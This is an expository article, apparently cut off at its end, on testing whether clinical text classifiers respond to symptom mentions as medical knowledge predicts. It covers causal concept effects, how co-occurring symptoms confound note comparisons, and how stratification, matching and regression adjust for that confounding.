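# Testing whether clinical text classifiers respond to symptoms as medical knowledge says they should, and how co-occurring symptoms confound the test

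## What a diagnostic text classifier predicts and how a shift in its prediction is measured

A diagnostic text classifier takes a written description of a patient and assigns a probability to each disease on a fixed list. The probabilities sum to one and form the predicted disease distribution. Developers propose such classifiers for patient intake, triage and second opinions. One way to examine a classifier is to compare its output for texts that mention a symptom, such as chest pain, with its output for texts that do not, and check whether the difference, called the shift, agrees with medical knowledge. The main obstacle is confounding, which mixes the symptom's effect on the prediction with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Patients with chest pain are often short of breath as well, so a shift attributed to the pain may be due to the shortness of breath.

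Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, trained a classifier of this kind on Symptom2Disease, a public set of 1,200 short first-person accounts spread evenly over 24 conditions. A language model with nine billion parameters turns each account into one score per condition, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_k is the score of disease k, then

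P(disease k | text) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_24))

Every disease receives something above zero, and whatever one disease gains the others lose.

Other designs differ in ways that affect measurement. In *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, Romanus, Jordan and Shetty (2025) began with softmax over 49 diseases, then switched to sparsemax, which gives exactly zero to all but the leading candidates, because the probability in their data was concentrated on a few diseases. A general-purpose language model can also serve as the classifier. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) put a lettered list of diagnoses in the prompt and took the model's log-probability for each letter as the answer. The models that van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) tested in *What Do You See in this Patient?* can assign several diagnoses to one hospital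 stay, so each diagnosis has its own probability and the probabilities need not sum to one.

### Texts, words and concepts

A classifier's input may be a clinician's note, a patient's own account or a dialogue made from a record. Van Aken and colleagues used admission notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Ahmed's first-person accounts average 31 words, and nobody has documented where they came from. For the disease-detection part of its benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to write posts of about 310 words in the style of a medical forum, each from a list of symptoms fixed in advance. Romanus and colleagues converted structured records from the DDXPlus dataset into dialogue. A classifier that does well on one of these kinds of text may do badly on another, because a 31-word complaint about a rash has none of the shorthand,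 medication history and additional illnesses common in hospital notes.

In all of them, the thing being tested is a concept, a meaning that can be worded in many ways. "Chest pain", "a tight feeling behind my breastbone" and "my chest hurts" express one concept. "Denies chest pain" contains the words "chest pain" but means the opposite. Here, a symptom mention is a passage indicating that the patient has the symptom now, which excludes denials and reports of past symptoms, such as pain that went away last year.

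Text-processing methods can easily fail to separate words from the concepts they express. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual numerical measures of sentence similarity can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close to each other. A concept can also remain in a text after the words that name it are removed. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) notes that a classifier could probably still identify the politician a news article is about after the name is deleted. Similarly, a classifier could probably still infer chest pain from a note that no longer contains those words but mentions the electrocardiogram and the nitroglycerin. Romanus and colleagues describe chest pain as a concept but flag its presence by key words such as "chest", which could also flag a chest infection.

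### The model, the patients and the body

When a text mentions chest pain, a classifier may predict a higher probability of angina, which is pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle. That increase describes how the model behaves. It doesn't measure how often patients with chest pain have angina, which researchers establish by counting cases and which will differ between an emergency department and a family practice. It also doesn't show what produces the pain in the body.

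People confuse these, partly because the word "cause" comes up in discussions of all of them. In the body, angina causes chest pain, so a painkiller might remove the pain but would leave the arteries as they were. In the classifier, the influence runs the other way, from the mention of the symptom to the probability of the disease. Toker and colleagues built their data to follow the direction in the body. They draw the disease first and let it determine the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the true disease. They therefore give no "true effect" of headache on disease to compare with a model's reaction, although they do give true effects for the other two tasks in their benchmark.

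*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of diagram to distinguish the world from the model. The first shows how texts arise, with arrows running from concepts to the text and then to the prediction. The second shows how a model reaches its answer, with arrows running from the text to the concepts the model picks up and then to the prediction. In the second kind, headache might count as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis, whether or not neurologists agree. A classifier can have a link that doesn't exist in patients or lack one that is well established in medicine.

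Accuracy, the share of texts for which the top-ranked disease is correct, reveals little about how a model responds to a particular symptom. It is measured on unaltered texts, where most diseases show several signs at once, and it ignores any change in the prediction that leaves the top-ranked disease the same. On Ahmed's 240 test cases, the language model scored 95.42%, while a simple linear classifier using weighted counts of words and word pairs scored 98.75%, so a model can evidently do very well on these texts without much grasp of meaning.

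Liao and colleagues measure a model's preference for a diagnosis by its margin, the log-probability of that diagnosis minus that of its closest rival. When they removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease of muscle weakness, from the description of a patient who had the disease, one model's margin fell by 9.50. The probability of the disease relative to its closest rival therefore fell by a factor of about 13,000. The disease still ranked first, so accuracy did not change. They also asked five medically trained reviewers to judge 130 combinations of findings that had strongly moved the models' margins. The reviewers judged 11 to be invalid or shortcut-like, including cases where "no recent travel" raised support for an asthma attack. Because the sample was deliberately rich in suspicious combinations, this result shows that such errors occur in models with respectable scores,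 but not how common they are.

Two models can also perform about equally well but behave differently. Van Aken and colleagues compared three models that they had trained on the same notes. The models scored 83.75, 83.54 and 82.81 for diagnoses on a standard measure of ranking quality, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But when the researchers rewrote every test note to describe the patient as transgender, the highest-scoring model lowered its probabilities for most diagnoses, while the other two changed much less. The researchers looked only at how the predictions changed, not at whether the new predictions were right, because a clinical record covers only one of the paths a patient's care could have taken. The measures below likewise cover only the change in prediction.

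### CaCE and ICaCE

To find out how a symptom affects a model's prediction, we have to change the symptom and leave the rest of the case alone. Judea Pearl's do-operator denotes this kind of change. Let C be 1 if the patient has chest pain and 0 if not. Conditioning on C = 1 means selecting the texts in which chest pain occurs, along with whatever tends to accompany it. In contrast, do(C = 1) means adding chest pain to a case by intervention, regardless of what else the case contains.

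Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, applied the idea to classifiers, using street photographs as an example. Cars and bicycles often appear together, so photographs with cars tend to get high scores for "bicycle". Editing the cars out and scoring the photographs again shows whether the cars themselves affect the score.

Their definition begins with an account of how an input comes about, and it carries over from images to text. A text X is the product of a set of concepts and a remainder ε, which covers style, word choice and anything else that the concepts leave open:

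X = g(C, other concepts, ε)

Write f(X) for the predicted disease distribution and E for the average over cases. The causal concept effect is then

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

CaCE is the average prediction if every case had chest pain, minus the average prediction if none did. Since f(X) holds one probability per disease, CaCE also has one number per disease, which can be positive or negative.

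The individual version, ICaCE, concerns a single case x:

ICaCE(x) = f(x with C = 1) − f(x with C = 0)

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) defines the individual effect for restaurant reviews, where the fixed background is one diner's evening and the concept might be food quality. The average of the individual effects over many cases estimates CaCE. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a related measure for diagnosis, the Counterfactual Probability Gap, which measures how a model's confidence in a diagnosis changes when a chosen finding is edited. The idea comes from medical training, where teachers ask students how a diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent.

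Goyal and colleagues calculated one CaCE exactly. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. For each test image, they computed the difference between the network's outputs for the original and for a copy with the colour flipped. They gave each difference the appropriate sign and averaged them. The average was zero, and the network had learned not to use colour even though colour predicted the right answer 90% of the time.

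The definition of CaCE leaves two choices open when the concept is a symptom. The first is what C = 0 means. A text without chest pain may deny it or never mention it, and a classifier may treat these cases differently. The second is whether other symptoms can change too. Goyal and colleagues hold all other concepts fixed, which gives a direct effect, while Toker and colleagues let concepts that depend on the changed one change with it, which gives a total effect. Two studies can therefore report different CaCEs for the same symptom and model, and both can be correct.

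In practice, nobody has the note that the same patient would have produced without the pain. An investigator can write a substitute or train a model not to use the symptom. The easiest option is to compare the notes of different patients, a calculation known as CONEXP, but this reintroduces confounding.

### How large is a shift?

For example, a classifier might cover three diseases: angina, bronchitis (inflamed airways) and reflux (stomach acid rising into the gullet). Two versions of a text differ only in whether the patient has chest pain.

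| Disease | Without chest pain | With chest pain | Signed change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angina | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | +1.35 |
| Bronchitis | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.41 |
| Reflux | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.54 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | |

The signed changes are the ICaCE of this text. They have to sum to zero, because both columns of probabilities sum to one: angina can gain 0.20 only if other diseases give up 0.20 between them. (For models like those of van Aken and colleagues, with a separate probability for each diagnosis, this does not hold, and a symptom can raise everything at once.)

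The absolute sum measures the whole shift as one number by adding the changes without their signs, which gives 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40. It counts all the moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Half of the sum, 0.20, is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no disease in common. This distance equals the largest change in the probability of any group of diseases. Here that group is "bronchitis or reflux", whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70.

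A single number like this is useful for comparing how strongly models react, but it doesn't show direction. If the two columns of probabilities were swapped, so that chest pain lowered angina from 0.30 to 0.10, the absolute sum would still be 0.40 and the total variation distance 0.20, even though the classifier would now have the relation backwards. Toker and colleagues report that changes to headache shifted one fine-tuned model's probabilities by an absolute sum of 0.398 on average and GPT-4o's by 0.369. These figures don't show whether headache made migraine more or less likely. Any comparison with medical knowledge needs the signed change for each disease, which also shows where the probability went. When Ahmed removed the clause about silvery scales from a description of psoriasis, psoriasis fell from above 99.99% to 0.12% and impetigo, a bacterial skin infection, rose to 99.59%. It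 is reasonable to consider impetigo for an itchy, cracked rash, but not to be almost certain of it.

Papers use the name CaCE for different quantities. Feder and colleagues define it as the absolute sum, so a change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) has a CaCE of 0.6. Goyal and colleagues, and Toker and colleagues, use it for the signed change. The signed meaning is more useful for diagnosis, and the other quantity can be called the "absolute sum".

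Signed changes can cancel out when they are averaged over cases. Suppose that chest pain raises the prediction for angina by 0.3 in texts about older patients and lowers it by 0.3 in an equal number of texts about younger ones. The average is zero, the same as for a model whose prediction does not depend on chest pain. Taking the absolute value of the average does not help, because the changes have already cancelled. The "absolute causal concept effect" of Abraham and colleagues and the score by which Toker and colleagues rank concepts by overall importance both have this limitation, since both start from CaCE. The sensitivity scores quoted above for headache start from the absolute changes in individual texts, so opposite shifts cannot cancel. In the angina example, the average absolute change is 0.3 while the average signed change is zero, which shows that chest pain shifts the prediction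 strongly in opposite directions. A histogram of the individual effects would show this more clearly.

Probabilities also compress change near 0 and 1. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), avoid this because they are zero at a probability of 0.50, fall without limit as p approaches 0, and rise without limit as p approaches 1. In the table, bronchitis and reflux both lose 0.10, but reflux started lower and so loses proportionally more, as the last column shows. The odds of angina go from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. The same factor would raise a disease from 0.50 to 0.79, but from 0.99 only to 0.997. An average of probability changes over many texts therefore depends on how sure the model was to begin with as well as on how it responds to the symptom.

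Ahmed's results show how much the compression of probabilities near 100% can hide. In a description of malaria, removing "severe shaking chills" lowered the probability from 99.98% to 99.96%. Ahmed takes such small changes as a sign that the remaining symptoms still support the diagnosis. That is fair, but the odds fell by roughly half, from about 5,000 to 1 to about 2,500 to 1. In a description of asthma, every probability was reported as 100.00% before and after each removal, and nobody can recover the log-odds from such rounded numbers. Experimenters who may want the log-odds should store the raw scores.

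Log-odds are the better scale when predictions are close to 0 or 1, when starting probabilities vary widely between texts, or when the shift is compared with a likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio is the medical measure of how strongly a finding supports a disease, and it multiplies the odds. Liao and colleagues use a similar measure, the margin, which compares a disease with its nearest rival instead of with all other diseases combined. In the table, the margin of angina against bronchitis rises from −1.79 to −0.51.

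Probabilities are better for measuring changes that a user of the system would notice. A disease that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gains 2.3 in log-odds, more than angina does in the table, but no clinician would act on it. Log-odds are also undefined at a probability of exactly zero, which sparsemax routinely produces. Neither scale gives a patient's risk unless the classifier is calibrated, meaning that among texts given 0.30 for angina, about 30% of the patients have it. Ahmed did not test for calibration, and Liao and colleagues state that their margins are not calibrated probabilities. A shift of +0.20 therefore shows how much the model's output changed, but not whether that change is the right size for a patient with chest pain.

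## Comparing notes with and without a symptom, and how co-occurring symptoms mislead

The simplest test of a classifier's response to chest pain uses notes that already exist. An investigator labels each note according to whether the patient has chest pain, averages the predicted disease distributions within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Goyal and colleagues introduced this calculation as a baseline under the name CONEXP, for conditional expectation. With n₁ notes that mention the symptom (C = 1) and n₀ that do not (C = 0),

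CONEXP = (1/n₁) × [sum of f(x) over notes with C = 1] − (1/n₀) × [sum of f(x) over notes with C = 0]

This estimates E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0], which is the CaCE formula without the do-operator. Like CaCE, it gives one signed number per disease, although Feder and colleagues again report the absolute sum.

CONEXP needs no rewritten texts and no access to the inside of the model, so it works even for a commercial system that returns only probabilities. It is also easy to run on a large scale. The calculation for chest pain in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* covered 15,000 test cases, enough to leave little random error. But a large sample doesn't correct the errors that arise if some notes are in the wrong group, or if the groups differ in more than chest pain.

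### Labelling symptom mentions

A keyword search is the easiest way to sort the notes, but it makes predictable mistakes. *The Best of Both Worlds*, a study of infections from urinary catheters, lists negation, timing, uncertainty and synonyms as the places where simple rules fail on clinical notes. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, gives a sentence that combines several of these: the patient denies chest pain, a sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's lipids stay high. A search for "chest pain" or "heart attack" would match that sentence, though the patient has had neither.

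Instructions in a note can also mention a symptom without reporting that the patient has it. *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (McMurry, Phelan and colleagues, 2025) cites lines such as "Use albuterol inhaler as needed for difficulty breathing", which describe when to take a drug. The rules in *Identifying Asthma-Related Symptoms From Electronic Health Records* needed separate phrase lists for denials, past episodes, other people's symptoms and general advice to return if symptoms appear.

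Even a labeller that looks for such phrases can mislabel medical idioms. "History of heart failure" usually means that the patient still has heart failure, but Stinard's rule-based labeller treated the condition as resolved. Similarly, "a three-day history of chest pain" describes the current complaint, while "a history of chest pain" may refer to pain from years ago.

The group of notes without the symptom also mixes notes that deny it with notes that never mention it. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) uses three labels, "yes", "no" and "not documented", and instructs the language model not to treat a missing mention as evidence of absence. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) records affirmed and negated symptoms as separate variables. Either scheme lets an investigator calculate CONEXP twice, once against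 notes that deny the symptom and once against notes that don't mention it. The results may well differ, because clinicians choose what to ask about and write down.

How often do labellers get it wrong? Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, cut 264 simulated interviews between doctors and patients into 3,085 short excerpts, and human coders marked which of 16 symptoms each excerpt mentioned. The coders agreed closely. The researchers then gave nine language models the same task with short, untuned prompts. The scores for GPT-4.1, the best of the nine overall, show its precision (the share of flagged excerpts that really mention the symptom) and its recall (the share of real mentions that it flagged):

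| Symptom | Excerpts mentioning it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 983 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cough | 707 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Shortness of breath | 520 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Misses were far more common than false alarms, so most of the mislabeled excerpts are in the comparison group. The accuracy that Davis and colleagues report for pain, 0.79, implies that these scores refer to the 2,087 excerpts that contain some symptom. If so, GPT-4.1 flagged about 677 excerpts for pain, 609 of them correctly, and left about 1,410 unflagged, of which 374 did mention pain. So 90% of the "with pain" group mentioned pain, but so did 26.5% of the "without pain" group. If the errors are unrelated to the classifier's predictions, the measured difference shrinks to 0.90 − 0.265 = 0.635 of its true size. For example, a true difference of 0.36 would be measured as 0.23.

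Labelling errors that are related to the classifier's predictions can bias the result as well as dilute it. If a labeller catches "crushing chest pain" but misses "a bit of tightness", and the classifier reacts more strongly to the dramatic wording, CONEXP will overstate the response to chest pain in general. If the labeller searches for the keyword "chest" and so counts chest infections as chest pain, CONEXP will show chest pain raising the probability of pneumonia.

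Better labelling is possible. McMurry and colleagues wrote prompts based on their human chart reviewers' guidelines and chose the one that worked best on a separate set of notes. GPT-4 then reached an F1 score, which balances precision and recall, of 91.4% on respiratory symptoms in emergency notes. Diagnosis codes, which are convenient because hospitals already store them, scored 45.1%. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4. But in *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose extraction model used without further training found only a quarter of the negations in German emergency notes. A labeller like that would put most notes containing "no thoracic pain" in the group with chest pain.

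Label quality can decide what a study finds. In *High-Throughput Phenotyping of the Symptoms of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, a system for distinguishing types of dementia scored 0.83 when a language model had extracted the symptoms and 0.59 when search patterns had, on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance. Anyone reporting CONEXP should therefore read a random sample of notes from each group and publish the labels' error rates. They should check the negatives as well as the positives. *VERGE* (2026), a system for finding symptoms of early-onset bowel cancer in notes, does not automatically accept a "no", because a failure to cite evidence for a finding doesn't prove that the finding is absent.

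### The breathlessness example

Now suppose that every label is right. A classifier gives heart disease a probability of 0.8 if the note mentions breathlessness and 0.2 if it does not. It uses nothing else in the note. Breathlessness appears in 90% of the notes with chest pain and in 30% of the notes without it. The average predictions for heart disease are

with chest pain: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

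without chest pain: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

CONEXP for chest pain is 0.74 − 0.38 = 0.36. The true CaCE is zero, because adding chest pain to a note or removing it does not change the classifier's output. The 0.36 difference comes entirely from breathlessness, which co-occurs with chest pain.

A diagram of how the notes arise shows where the number comes from. Heart disease causes both chest pain and breathlessness, so it has an arrow to each. Both symptoms have arrows to the text, and the text has an arrow to the prediction. In this classifier, mentions of chest pain in the text don't affect the prediction. But chest pain and the prediction are still connected by what Pearl calls a back-door path, which runs against the arrow from chest pain to heart disease, then forward through breathlessness and the text to the prediction. Selecting notes with chest pain selects patients with heart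 disease, who tend to be breathless, and the classifier responds to the breathlessness. Adding chest pain to a note by intervention doesn't change whether the patient has heart disease or is breathless, so it doesn't change the prediction through this path.

This is confounding, and it is particularly hard to notice here because the CONEXP result matches the medical knowledge that chest pain is evidence of heart disease. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the classifier has learned the connection. The classifier would also do well on most test notes, since most patients with chest pain are also breathless. It would fail on a patient with chest pain and normal breathing, giving a 0.2 probability of heart disease, the same as for someone with neither symptom.

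When the effects of two symptoms on the prediction simply add, the size of the error follows a rule:

CONEXP = effect of the symptom + effect of its companion × difference in how common the companion is

In the example this is 0 + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.36. Confounding disappears if the classifier does not respond to the companion, or if the companion is equally common in both groups. Adding more notes doesn't change either of these, so with 15,000 cases the estimate would only get closer to 0.36.

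### When co-occurrence hides an effect

The rule also shows that the error can go the other way. Suppose a different classifier does use chest pain, which raises the probability of heart disease by 0.2, while a cough lowers it by 0.4 because it points to the lungs. A note with neither symptom gets 0.5. The notes come from a chest clinic, where much of the pain is due to infections, so 70% of the notes with chest pain mention a cough, against 20% of the others. The averages are

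with chest pain: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

without chest pain: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42

CONEXP is zero even though the classifier raises its prediction for heart disease by 0.2 in every note to which chest pain is added. If 80% of the notes with chest pain mentioned a cough instead of 70%, CONEXP would be −0.04, and the classifier would appear to treat chest pain as evidence against heart disease.

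An investigator therefore can't treat CONEXP as an upper limit on the true effect. Feder and colleagues compared it with true effects and found it too low more often than too high. CONEXP also changes with the collection of notes, so the same classifier could have a CONEXP of zero in the chest clinic and a large one in a cardiology ward.

### Comparing like with like

The remedy is to compare notes that agree on the companion symptom. Stratifying means dividing the notes into groups, or strata, by whether they mention breathlessness, and calculating the difference for chest pain inside each. With 100 notes of each kind, the first example looks like this:

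| | Notes with chest pain | Notes without chest pain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless | 90 notes, prediction 0.8 | 30 notes, prediction 0.8 | 0 |
| Not breathless | 10 notes, prediction 0.2 | 70 notes, prediction 0.2 | 0 |
| All notes | 100 notes, average 0.74 | 100 notes, average 0.38 | 0.36 |

Within each stratum, chest pain makes no difference, which matches how this classifier behaves. Stratifying by cough works equally well for the chest clinic, where the difference is 0.2 both among notes with a cough (0.3 − 0.1) and among the rest (0.7 − 0.5).

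The investigator averages the differences over the strata to get a single figure, which depends on the choice of weights when the differences are unequal. Suppose that chest pain added 0.3 to the prediction in notes that mention breathlessness and 0.1 in the others. Of the 200 notes in the table, 120 mention breathlessness, so the average effect over all notes is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. Over only the notes with chest pain, 90% of which mention breathlessness, it is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28. Both averages are correct, but they describe different sets of notes, so the investigator should report which set was used.

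Matching applies the same idea note by note. For each note with chest pain, the investigator finds a note without it that agrees on every other labelled symptom, then takes the difference between the two predictions. Abraham and colleagues use a version of this in their restaurant benchmark. To estimate what a review would have scored with bad food, they use a real review of another meal that has bad food and the same labels for service, noise and ambiance. In the breathlessness example, a breathless patient with chest pain is matched with a breathless patient without it, and the difference is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The table also shows a practical problem, since 90 breathless patients with chest pain have to share 30 possible partners.

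Abraham and colleagues do not count matching among the methods that control for confounding. That seems too harsh, because if two notes agree on breathlessness, it can't cause a difference between their predictions. But a matched note still differs from the original in everything nobody labelled, so the difference in prediction for a single pair is noisy even when the average over pairs is sound.

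Regression adjustment replaces the strata with an equation. The investigator fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from all the labelled symptoms together, then reads off what the equation gives when chest pain changes and the rest stay put. Abraham and colleagues do this with a method called S-Learner, which uses logistic regression. In the breathlessness example the fitted equation would be

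prediction = 0.2 + 0.6 × breathlessness + 0 × chest pain

If the investigator left breathlessness out, the coefficient for chest pain would be 0.36.

Another way to see why this works is to look at prediction errors, or residuals. The investigator predicts both the classifier's output and the presence of chest pain from the companion symptoms alone, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. Here breathlessness predicts the output perfectly, so there is no error for chest pain to explain. Albano, Di Maria and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Forests for Discovering Diagnostic Language in Electronic Health Records*, apply this residual method to the MIMIC-III hospital notes, taking one word at a time as the treatment and the other words as possible confounders. Their outcome is the diagnosis the hospital recorded, so they study what clinicians did, not how a classifier behaves.

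A text classifier is easier to test than a clinician. A clinician sees the patient's colour, hears the voice and may know the family, and the note may not record any of this. The classifier has only the text, so anything that confounds the effect of chest pain on its prediction must be in the text, where an investigator could in principle find it.

### Direct and total effects

Which co-occurring symptoms an investigator should hold fixed depends on whether one symptom causes another. In the example, the choice is simple because heart disease causes both symptoms and neither causes the other. But pain can also make people breathe shallowly and feel short of breath. The diagram then needs an arrow from chest pain to breathlessness, and "the effect of chest pain on the prediction" has two meanings.

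The direct effect of chest pain, measured with every other symptom held fixed, shows whether the classifier uses the mention of the pain. The total effect also lets the symptoms that depend on the pain change, so it shows how different the prediction would be for the same patient if the pain had never started.

Suppose, with the classifier and notes unchanged, that 90% of the patients with chest pain are breathless and that 60% of those same patients would be breathless without the pain. The classifier responds only to breathlessness, so the direct effect of chest pain is still zero. The total effect for these patients is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.18. CONEXP is 0.36. Half of this comes from breathlessness that the pain causes, and half from breathlessness that these patients would have had anyway.

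Stratifying by breathlessness gives the direct effect, but not the total effect, because it removes the part that runs through breathlessness. To estimate the total effect, one would instead stratify by heart disease, the common cause, if the records reliably showed who has it. The 60% figure, and even the arrow from pain to breathlessness, have to come from medical knowledge because one cannot infer them from the notes alone. Feder and colleagues suggest that a doctor can help draw the diagram, which makes medicine better suited to this kind of analysis than most uses of text.

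The direct effect is usually more informative for checking a classifier against textbook statements about a symptom, because it shows whether the model responds to the symptom itself. But a symptom's diagnostic value in a textbook normally comes from comparing real patients whose other symptoms also varied, so the direct effect may differ from the published figure even when the model is working correctly.

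### The limits of adjustment

Adjustment removes only the influence of what the investigator has labelled, and a label is often cruder than the text. "Breathless" covers both someone who puffs on the stairs and someone who can't finish a sentence. Suppose that, among breathless patients, 70% of those with chest pain have severe breathlessness, compared with 30% of those without, and that a classifier gives heart disease a score of 0.9 when breathlessness is severe and 0.6 when it is mild. The average score is then 0.81 for breathless patients with chest pain and 0.69 for those without. Chest pain seems to add 0.12, even though this classifier also ignores chest pain.

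Writing style can confound the comparison in the same way as a co-occurring symptom. Feder and colleagues imagine a doctor who writes wordy notes and sees more severely depressed patients than other doctors do. A classifier could learn to associate the wordy style with depression. Any symptom this doctor tends to record would then appear to raise the prediction, and few investigators would think to stratify by wordiness.

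Mislabelling a co-occurring symptom is just as damaging. In the breathlessness example, suppose the labeller finds only 63% of the breathless notes, which is GPT-4.1's recall in the benchmark, and raises no false alarms. The notes labelled breathless still show a difference of zero. But among the notes labelled "not breathless", 77% of those with chest pain come from patients who are in fact breathless, compared with 14% of those without chest pain. The difference in this stratum is therefore 0.38, larger than the 0.36 the investigator set out to correct. Averaged over both strata, the apparent effect of chest pain is 0.24, so the adjustment has removed only a third of the error.

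Labelling more companions, and in more detail, leads to a different problem. Sixteen symptoms that are each present or absent make 65,536 combinations, far more than the 3,085 excerpts in the benchmark. Most strata will be empty, and many others will contain notes with chest pain but none without, or the reverse. A stratum like that has no comparison to offer. The requirement that every combination of companions should occur both with and without the symptom is known as overlap:

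0 < P(C = 1 | companions) < 1

In the breathlessness example, the probability of chest pain is 90/120 = 0.75 among breathless patients and 10/80 = 0.125 among the others, so overlap holds. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 still cause problems, even when overlap holds. One way to adjust is to weight each note by one divided by the probability of its own chest pain label given its companion symptoms, so that the groups with and without chest pain have the same mix of breathless and other patients. Each of the ten notes with chest pain and no breathlessness then gets a weight of 8, and together they supply 40% of the chest pain group's average. If there were only one such note, it would supply the same 40% by itself.

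Regression does not solve the problem of empty strata, because it estimates the effect of chest pain in them by assuming it is the same as in the other strata. The output does not show whether this assumption is wrong.

Adjusting for the whole text does not remove the need to choose which co-occurring symptoms to adjust for. Gui and Veitch (2022) explain why in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, using the effect of a polite or rude email on how quickly someone replies. The text determines whether an email is polite, so given the whole text, the probability of politeness is always 0 or 1, which violates the overlap assumption. Similarly, no two notes can have identical wording and differ in whether they mention chest pain.

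Gui and Veitch discard the part of the text that carries only the attribute under test and keep the part that also matters for confounding. They train a language model to predict the outcome twice for each text, once as if the attribute were present and once as if it were absent, and use the two predictions in place of the text, so they don't need to identify which words belong to which part. Under their assumptions, the two predictions contain all the information needed for adjustment. They then estimate how likely the attribute is given the two predictions, and use this probability and the predictions in a standard formula that estimates the direct effect for texts that have the attribute. In their tests, a simpler method that used only the predicted outcomes was noticeably biased, and its stated margins of error almost never included the true value.

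One of their assumptions is that the wording of the chest pain passage matters only through whether it conveys chest pain. This is doubtful for a diagnostic classifier, because a good one should react differently to "crushing" and "dull" pain.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, start from the passage itself. They divide a text into the focal part, such as the mention of a symptom, and everything else. The natural effect of the focal part includes whatever usually accompanies it, as CONEXP does. The isolated effect is

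average over the rest of the text of [outcome with the focal part − outcome without it]

with the same distribution of "the rest" on both sides. To estimate it, they have to summarise the rest of the text in numbers, and the choice of summary involves a trade-off. A detailed summary, such as the hundreds of numbers that a language model produces for a passage, leaves out little but makes it easy to guess whether the focal part is present, so overlap suffers. A short list of categories preserves overlap but may omit a confounder.

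They also show that the error from an omitted confounder is at most σ × ν × C_Y × C_D. Both σ, which measures how badly the summary predicts the outcome, and ν, which measures how poor the overlap is, can be estimated from the data. The investigator has to assume values for C_Y and C_D, which measure how strongly the omitted material is related to the outcome and to the focal part, respectively. Dividing the size of the estimated effect by σ × ν gives a robustness value, the level C_Y × C_D would have to reach before the sign of the effect was in doubt.

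In a test on Amazon reviews with constructed outcomes, Lin and colleagues increased the number of word categories in the summary from two to nine. This moved the estimates closer to the true effects, which outweighed the harm from worse overlap. A harder test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs and compared the estimates with a clinical trial. Nearly all the summaries gave an effect in the right direction, but every 95% interval included zero. Two of the long language-model summaries gave estimates outside the trial's range of uncertainty, and reducing those summaries to 200 numbers brought both estimates inside it. The method has not been shown to work on clinical notes, where symptoms tend to be more tightly linked than the contents of a review.

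One of their checks, which would be easy to borrow, is to leave out something known to matter and see how far the estimate moves. An investigator who has adjusted for breathlessness, cough and fever can drop each from the adjustment in turn. If the estimate for chest pain rises sharply without breathlessness, as it would from 0 to 0.36 in the example, then an unlabelled co-occurring symptom of similar strength could shift it as much, and the investigator should ask whether one is likely.

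Some symptoms can't be separated by any of these methods. Pain can't spread to the left arm of a patient who has no pain, so for patients whose pain spreads, a direct effect of pain with its spread held fixed has no meaning. Feder and colleagues describe a similar case in which a patient's depression appears in the note only through the treatment the doctor recommended, so no version of the note can change the depression and keep the recommendation. An investigator can still treat the inseparable pair as one concept and measure its joint effect. For arm pain, an investigator can also make a narrower comparison between patients whose chest pain spreads to the arm and patients whose chest pain does not.

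## Editing the text: deleting, denying, adding and rewriting symptoms

Notes from two patients always differ in ways nobody has labelled. An investigator can avoid this by taking a single note, changing only the part about chest pain, and running the classifier on both versions. Breathlessness, writing style and everything else stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between the two predictions. If the edited note reads as it would have for the same patient without chest pain, the difference is the ICaCE of that case, but such an edit is hard to make.

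### Copies of the same cases

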